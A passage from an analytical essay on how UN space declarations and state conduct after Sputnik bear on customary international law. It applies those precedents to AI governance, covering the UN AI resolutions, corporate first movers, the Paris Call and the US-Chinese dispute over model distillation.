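The three positions differ over what must accompany a clear declaration. Cheng requires no practice. The Commission requires a general practice, however short, and Scharf requires one too but expects it to form faster in a period of upheaval. It is hard to use overflight to test these positions, because satellites were flying before the Assembly adopted either text. If passage was customary law by the mid-1960s, the Commission and Scharf can attribute that to the launches and the lack of protest, while a supporter of instant custom can attribute it to the declarations only by rejecting Cheng's own reading of them.

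The ban on national appropriation is a better test, since in 1961 nobody could occupy the Moon and there was almost no state practice. Cheng's theory would have real support if governments had treated the ban as binding from then on, but the American government's behaviour suggests that it did not. According to Cheng, the United States insisted in 1961 on keeping the principle out of a treaty. In 1966 it called for a treaty because it feared that the Soviet Union might land on the Moon first. It would have had less reason to worry if it had thought the resolutions already bound Moscow. This evidence is not conclusive, because states often put existing custom into a treaty to make it clearer or harder to deny.

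Passage through another country's airspace on the way to or from orbit is the opposite case, because there was some practice but no resolution declaring a right. In 1996 the UN's space committee asked its 61 members whether there were precedents for such passage by aerospace objects after re-entry, and whether custom covered it. Nie and Yang report that only 14 gave substantive answers. Germany, Pakistan, South Korea, Syria and the Czech Republic said that precedents did not mean a customary rule had formed. So conduct alone had not settled whether a right existed nearly forty years after Sputnik. But the comparison is imperfect, because such flights were much rarer than orbits and crossed airspace where states already had recognised sovereignty.

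The question still matters in practice because states have concluded no UN space treaty since the Moon Agreement of 1979. Later resolutions provide further evidence. The German space lawyer Stephan Hobe, quoted by Nie and Yang, thought that the Assembly's 1992 principles on nuclear power in space indicated a custom, but that states had still not fully consented to its 1986 principles on observing the Earth by satellite. If he is right, what states did and said after adopting a text mattered more than the adoption itself. Lee and Freeland (2003), in *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law*, still described the legal effect of such declarations as somewhat controversial. The subject has since widened, and *Customary International Law and Space Law* (2025), an encyclopedia chapter, also covers private companies, lunar settlements and space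 resources.

The strongest evidence for Cheng's theory would be a case from before the Outer Space Treaty took effect in October 1967 in which one government accused another of breaking the law solely for departing from one of the declarations, and the accused government accepted the charge. In the statements Cheng collected from the Assembly's debates, governments used milder language than that.

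## What the precedents are taken to show for AI

Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) is probably the best-known use of the space race in writing on AI governance. Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge. She calls AI "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms", as space was in the mid-twentieth century.

Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, takes the Outer Space Treaty as her precedent, rather than Sputnik's flight. Governments agreed on the treaty during the Cold War and before anyone had walked on the Moon, so she argues that people who think AI is too contentious for even general principles may be giving up too early. She regards the treaty's modest scope as a strength, because governments did not wait until they could foresee every problem. She also gives much of the credit to political leadership,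 describing how Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson balanced national defence against ideals of cooperation. The planning papers suggest a less idealistic Eisenhower, whose staff wanted a precedent for spy satellites. This does little to weaken her argument and may even strengthen it, since it means that governments can reach a useful treaty for selfish reasons.

Simon Chesterman, an international lawyer at the National University of Singapore, thinks she overstates the likeness. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025), he called the "blank sheet" line an exaggeration, and in a footnote to the journal version of January 2026 he added that neither space nor AI was ever truly blank. His later review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas is harder to reconcile with that footnote. In the review, *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman 2026), he lists space travel among the technologies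 that "truly opened up *terra incognita*" and contrasts it with AI, which mostly changes activities that existing jurisdictions already cover.

Both remarks can be right if orbit was new territory physically but not legally. In 1957 states already had the UN Charter and a firm rule about airspace, though they had not agreed how high it extends. The difference matters because whoever acts first writes the rule when there is no law, but other governments can judge a first mover's conduct against any law that already exists.

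Few writers on AI governance seem to cite Sputnik's overflight or Cheng directly. Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) is a natural place to look, since it draws on history and technology law. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites his earlier work for the idea that new state behaviour could produce customary law on AI. It mentions this as one route among several, and its example of a new framework is the European Union's AI Act, which is legislation. RAND, an American research institute, looked for historical lessons for AI in nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not in space.

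In *Time, Technology, and International Law*, Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, asks whether Scharf's "Grotian moments" could help the law respond to fast-moving technologies, and how secrecy and corporate power affect the making of custom. He poses these as research questions and does not answer them.

### The argument from early conduct

The space record can still support a serious argument about AI, though the argument is a reconstruction and not Harding's or Maas's own. When a technology is new, few states can use it and existing law fits it badly. The states that can use it act without asking and expect others to accept or copy what they do, as Lachs described. The other states gain little by objecting to something they cannot stop, and some hope to do it themselves. Armies, ministries and companies then make plans that depend on the conduct continuing. By the time governments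 negotiate a text, they are largely writing down what the leading states already do. If AI follows the same path, the United States and China are making its rules now, whether or not they intend to.

Harding writes that leading AI democracies should ask how "the examples we set" will shape the world, a line Chesterman's essay quotes. She is urging democracies to behave well, which is close to, but different from, predicting that their behaviour will become the rule.

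### Permission and restraint

Freedom of space was a permissive rule, so most states could accept it by doing nothing when satellites passed over them. Most proposed safety norms for AI require the states and companies that have the systems to change what they do, for example by testing a model before releasing it, reporting accidents, or not building some kinds of system. Each has a reason to wait for its rivals to change first, and the rest of the world cannot bring about these changes by staying silent.

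Restraint is also harder to read as evidence of law. A government that keeps AI out of its nuclear command system may believe the law requires this, or it may distrust the software. Under the rule in the *Lotus* case, restraint counts towards custom only if the state acts out of a sense of duty.

If AI norms can form at all the way freedom of space did after Sputnik, this should work best for freedoms. The nearest case may be autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. Their silence closely resembles that of 1957, and it is weak evidence for a similar reason. Sympathy explains it without any belief about the law, and these governments might well object when a different army uses the same weapons.

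They might find it awkward to object, though, because states that set a precedent cannot choose who relies on it. Chesterman recalls that some lawyers defended NATO's 1999 intervention over Kosovo as "illegal but legitimate", and that Russia later cited such arguments to justify annexing Crimea and invading Ukraine.

A permissive rule would add very little for ordinary AI development. Satellites needed one because they passed over other countries. A company that trains a model in Texas enters no other country's territory, and the United States needs no foreign consent to allow it. The precedent is more interesting for AI systems that act across borders.

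In the decade after Sputnik, states agreed to restraints by declaration and treaty, including bans on claiming the Moon and on putting nuclear weapons in orbit. They accepted the ban on territorial claims before anyone could have occupied territory there. Harding's comparison is strongest here, because it suggests agreeing on limits before anyone depends on the thing being limited. Chesterman thinks the main gap in AI governance is the lack of such red lines, above all for AI that people could not control or contain. He reports that one limit, on AI in nuclear command and control, appears to be gaining support.

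He is more pessimistic about the timing, because he thinks major changes to global institutions need a crisis, as the League of Nations needed the First World War and the UN the Second. He also finds that in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the more able states were to deploy such weapons, the less willing they have been to accept even non-binding limits. With satellites, by contrast, the most capable states stood to gain most from freedom of space.

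Defenders of early leadership could reply that a norm can hold without being law. Human rights are a fair example, since Chesterman notes that governments deliberately began with undemanding commitments that many states would join. In space, however, *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler 2025) finds broad agreement on matters such as removing debris and preventing collisions, but no workable way to turn even widely accepted norms into binding law. Sandler adds that treaties are the only rules that all spacefaring nations consistently observe. If that is right, a popular norm outside the treaties can still fail to restrain the states that matter most.

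### What the leading powers want

Both superpowers came to want spy satellites, which is the usual explanation for why Moscow stopped objecting to them. The United States and China both want advanced AI, so they may well agree that each is free to build it, but it is much less clear that they want the same limits on it.

This difference between the two cases may prove temporary, because American and Chinese interests could still converge. Chesterman sees signs that fears about cybersecurity were changing the political calculation by mid-2026, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. By then the Trump administration had provided for voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. If Beijing came to share these fears, both governments might want models tested, much as Washington and Moscow had both come to want reconnaissance.

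Other states might not simply adapt to whatever the two leaders prefer. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that the G7 members belonged to all seven of the prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred states belonged to none. States that took no part have not accepted what the others agreed. The Commission also gives weight to "specially affected" states, and Lubin asks whether for a new technology these are the users, the potential users or the victims. If victims count, the practice of a country whose hospitals suffer AI-assisted cyberattacks may help determine the rule, even if that country has never trained a model.

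### What other governments can see

No government could claim ignorance of Sputnik, but AI development is easier to hide. A government can learn of a large data centre from its size and power demand, but these don't reveal what model is being trained there or what the developer's own staff use it for. Lubin identifies trade secrecy as a further obstacle, besides the usual one of state secrecy. Even the American pre-release scrutiny included a classified benchmarking process, so other countries could not copy it or judge whether it was strict.

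The contrast is smaller than it first appears, because spy satellites were also only partly observable to other states. Those states could track the orbit but not inspect the camera, and the rule about passage was well supported before the rule about spying. Similarly, governments can observe which AI models go on sale, what safety policies companies publish and which chips a country refuses to export, so norms about those things could form early. They will have much more trouble forming a norm about what a laboratory does with a model it has not released.

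### Companies as the first movers

Governments launched the first satellites, but companies build most leading AI models. According to Chesterman, by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford University's AI index. He argues that the most important divide in AI governance may be between public and private power rather than between East and West or North and South.

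The conduct of leading AI companies is legally difficult to treat as custom in the making. Under conclusion 4(3) of the International Law Commission's text, the conduct of actors other than states and international organisations "is not practice that contributes to the formation, or expression" of customary rules, though it may be relevant when assessing what states do. Even if many companies published safety reports, they would not create custom unless governments required the reports, relied on them or defended them as a standard.

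In space, the treaty partly closes this gap by requiring states to authorise and supervise their companies' activities, so a launch licence is itself a government act. No general agreement requires states to do this for AI companies.

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fell out publicly over a request by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that its Claude model not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Under conclusion 4(3), Anthropic's request does not itself count toward a customary rule. The department's reaction is state conduct, and it weighs against a rule restricting these uses.

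Companies may have less independence than this suggests. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still play the decisive part in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out non-binding commitments on AI, even in forums where companies take part alongside them. Chesterman accepts that American export controls on chips show real state power, but he points out how easily a government can reverse itself. The Biden administration adopted controls on the internal parameters of some advanced models in January 2025, and its successor declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Both authors can be right, because Natorski is describing who controls the negotiations, while Chesterman is mainly concerned with who decides what gets built and released.

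A company's habits can still become an industry standard. In July 2023 the heads of seven American AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and that October the leaders of the G7 welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for developers. A government's endorsement of such a code can count as state conduct, but because the code is voluntary, the endorsement is poor evidence that the government thinks the law requires developers to follow it.

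### The UN's AI resolutions under Cheng's test

Cheng, writing about space, asked whether UN members believed they were stating binding rules and whether the wording expressed that belief clearly. Applying his test to the Assembly's resolutions on AI extends his argument, but the resolutions have much in common with the texts he studied.

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, without a vote in March 2024. The United States led it, and more than 120 other states backed it. Its most rule-like passage, as quoted in Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), calls on states "to refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that nobody could operate in compliance with human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. The first category adds little to existing law, because using such a system would already be illegal.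 The second could add a good deal, but "undue" is too vague to define a rule. The Assembly also affirmed that people's offline rights "must" be protected online, but that extends existing rights to a new setting.

The passage fails the second condition and does not seem to meet the first either. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a law journal note, concludes that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules and starts no process for drafting a binding text. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, welcomed it as a step "toward establishing clear international norms", which is not a description a government would give of law that already binds it. Cheng thought the language was too weak even in 1963, when the Assembly "solemnly" declared its principles for space.

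Resolution 78/265 covers only non-military AI. Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), comes closer to declaring law. Its preamble affirms that international law, including the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict, applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life of a military AI system. This resembles the first principle of the 1961 space resolution, that international law applies in outer space. But saying that law applies to the matters it governs is nearly circular, and it does not tell an army which uses are lawful. The resolution also required a vote, in which a large majority supported it and Russia and North Korea opposed it. A text that a major military power opposed is poor evidence of a belief that all members share, even though the votes against it do not prove that either state rejects the sentence about international law.

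Later UN texts have mostly built institutions and programmes. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, again without a vote. China sponsored it and the United States supported it, so the two could agree on wording that required neither to give anything up. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted that September, led to an international scientific panel on AI that first met in July 2026. In the Compact, states made commitments about their own laws but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

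To meet Cheng's conditions, the Assembly might instead affirm, for instance, that international law forbids any state to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, and the nuclear powers might each say in the debate that they were already bound. Cheng would then have had grounds to call the rule law that day. The Commission would still look for practice, in this case nuclear powers keeping a human in charge because they believed the law required it.

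Both superpowers supported the 1963 declaration on space, but neither of the two leading AI states, the United States and China, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call has its best chance of success as an industry norm. If the signatory companies make outside testing routine, customers and insurers may start to expect it from Google and Meta as well.

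### Distillation and conduct under protest

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using it to build competitors. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

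Neither government is reported to have brought up satellites. But the Cold War offers two examples, with different outcomes, of one power continuing to do something that another condemned.

One case is the U-2 spy plane. According to War on the Rocks, Eisenhower kept approving its flights despite Soviet protests because the intelligence was so valuable. Four years of flights gave the United States no right to fly spy planes over other countries, because the rule about airspace was already clear and the Soviet Union never accepted an exception to it. No settled rule prohibited spy satellites, and the Soviet Union stopped objecting to them within about three years of the first successful American mission. Repeating the conduct was not enough in either case, and opinion on satellites settled only after the Soviet Union, the main objector, dropped its objection.

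Distillation is more like the satellites in that no clear rule between states forbids it, and a company's terms of use bind only its customers. The complaints are also similar. The Soviet Union accepted satellites but objected to spying with them, and the American agencies object to rivals using distillation to copy American models on a large scale, while developers everywhere distill their own models.

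For now, no one can read silence as acceptance, because the United States has protested. The protest does not establish a prohibition, because a government can condemn conduct as harmful or unfair without claiming that it breaks international law. Under conclusion 4(3), the Chinese officials' defence matters more than anything the companies did, because it comes from a state. But the officials reportedly gave it in talks between governments, and a position that other states learn of only from unnamed sources carries less weight than a public one.

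The satellite dispute probably ended because both sides came to want the same thing. That is harder to imagine with distillation while American models stay ahead, since Chinese developers have reason to copy them and American companies have reason to prevent it. One unnamed American official in the Reuters report said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, though two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead, American companies might want to train on its outputs. Washington would then have the same kind of reason to drop its objection that Moscow had in 1963, though Beijing might have started to object by then.
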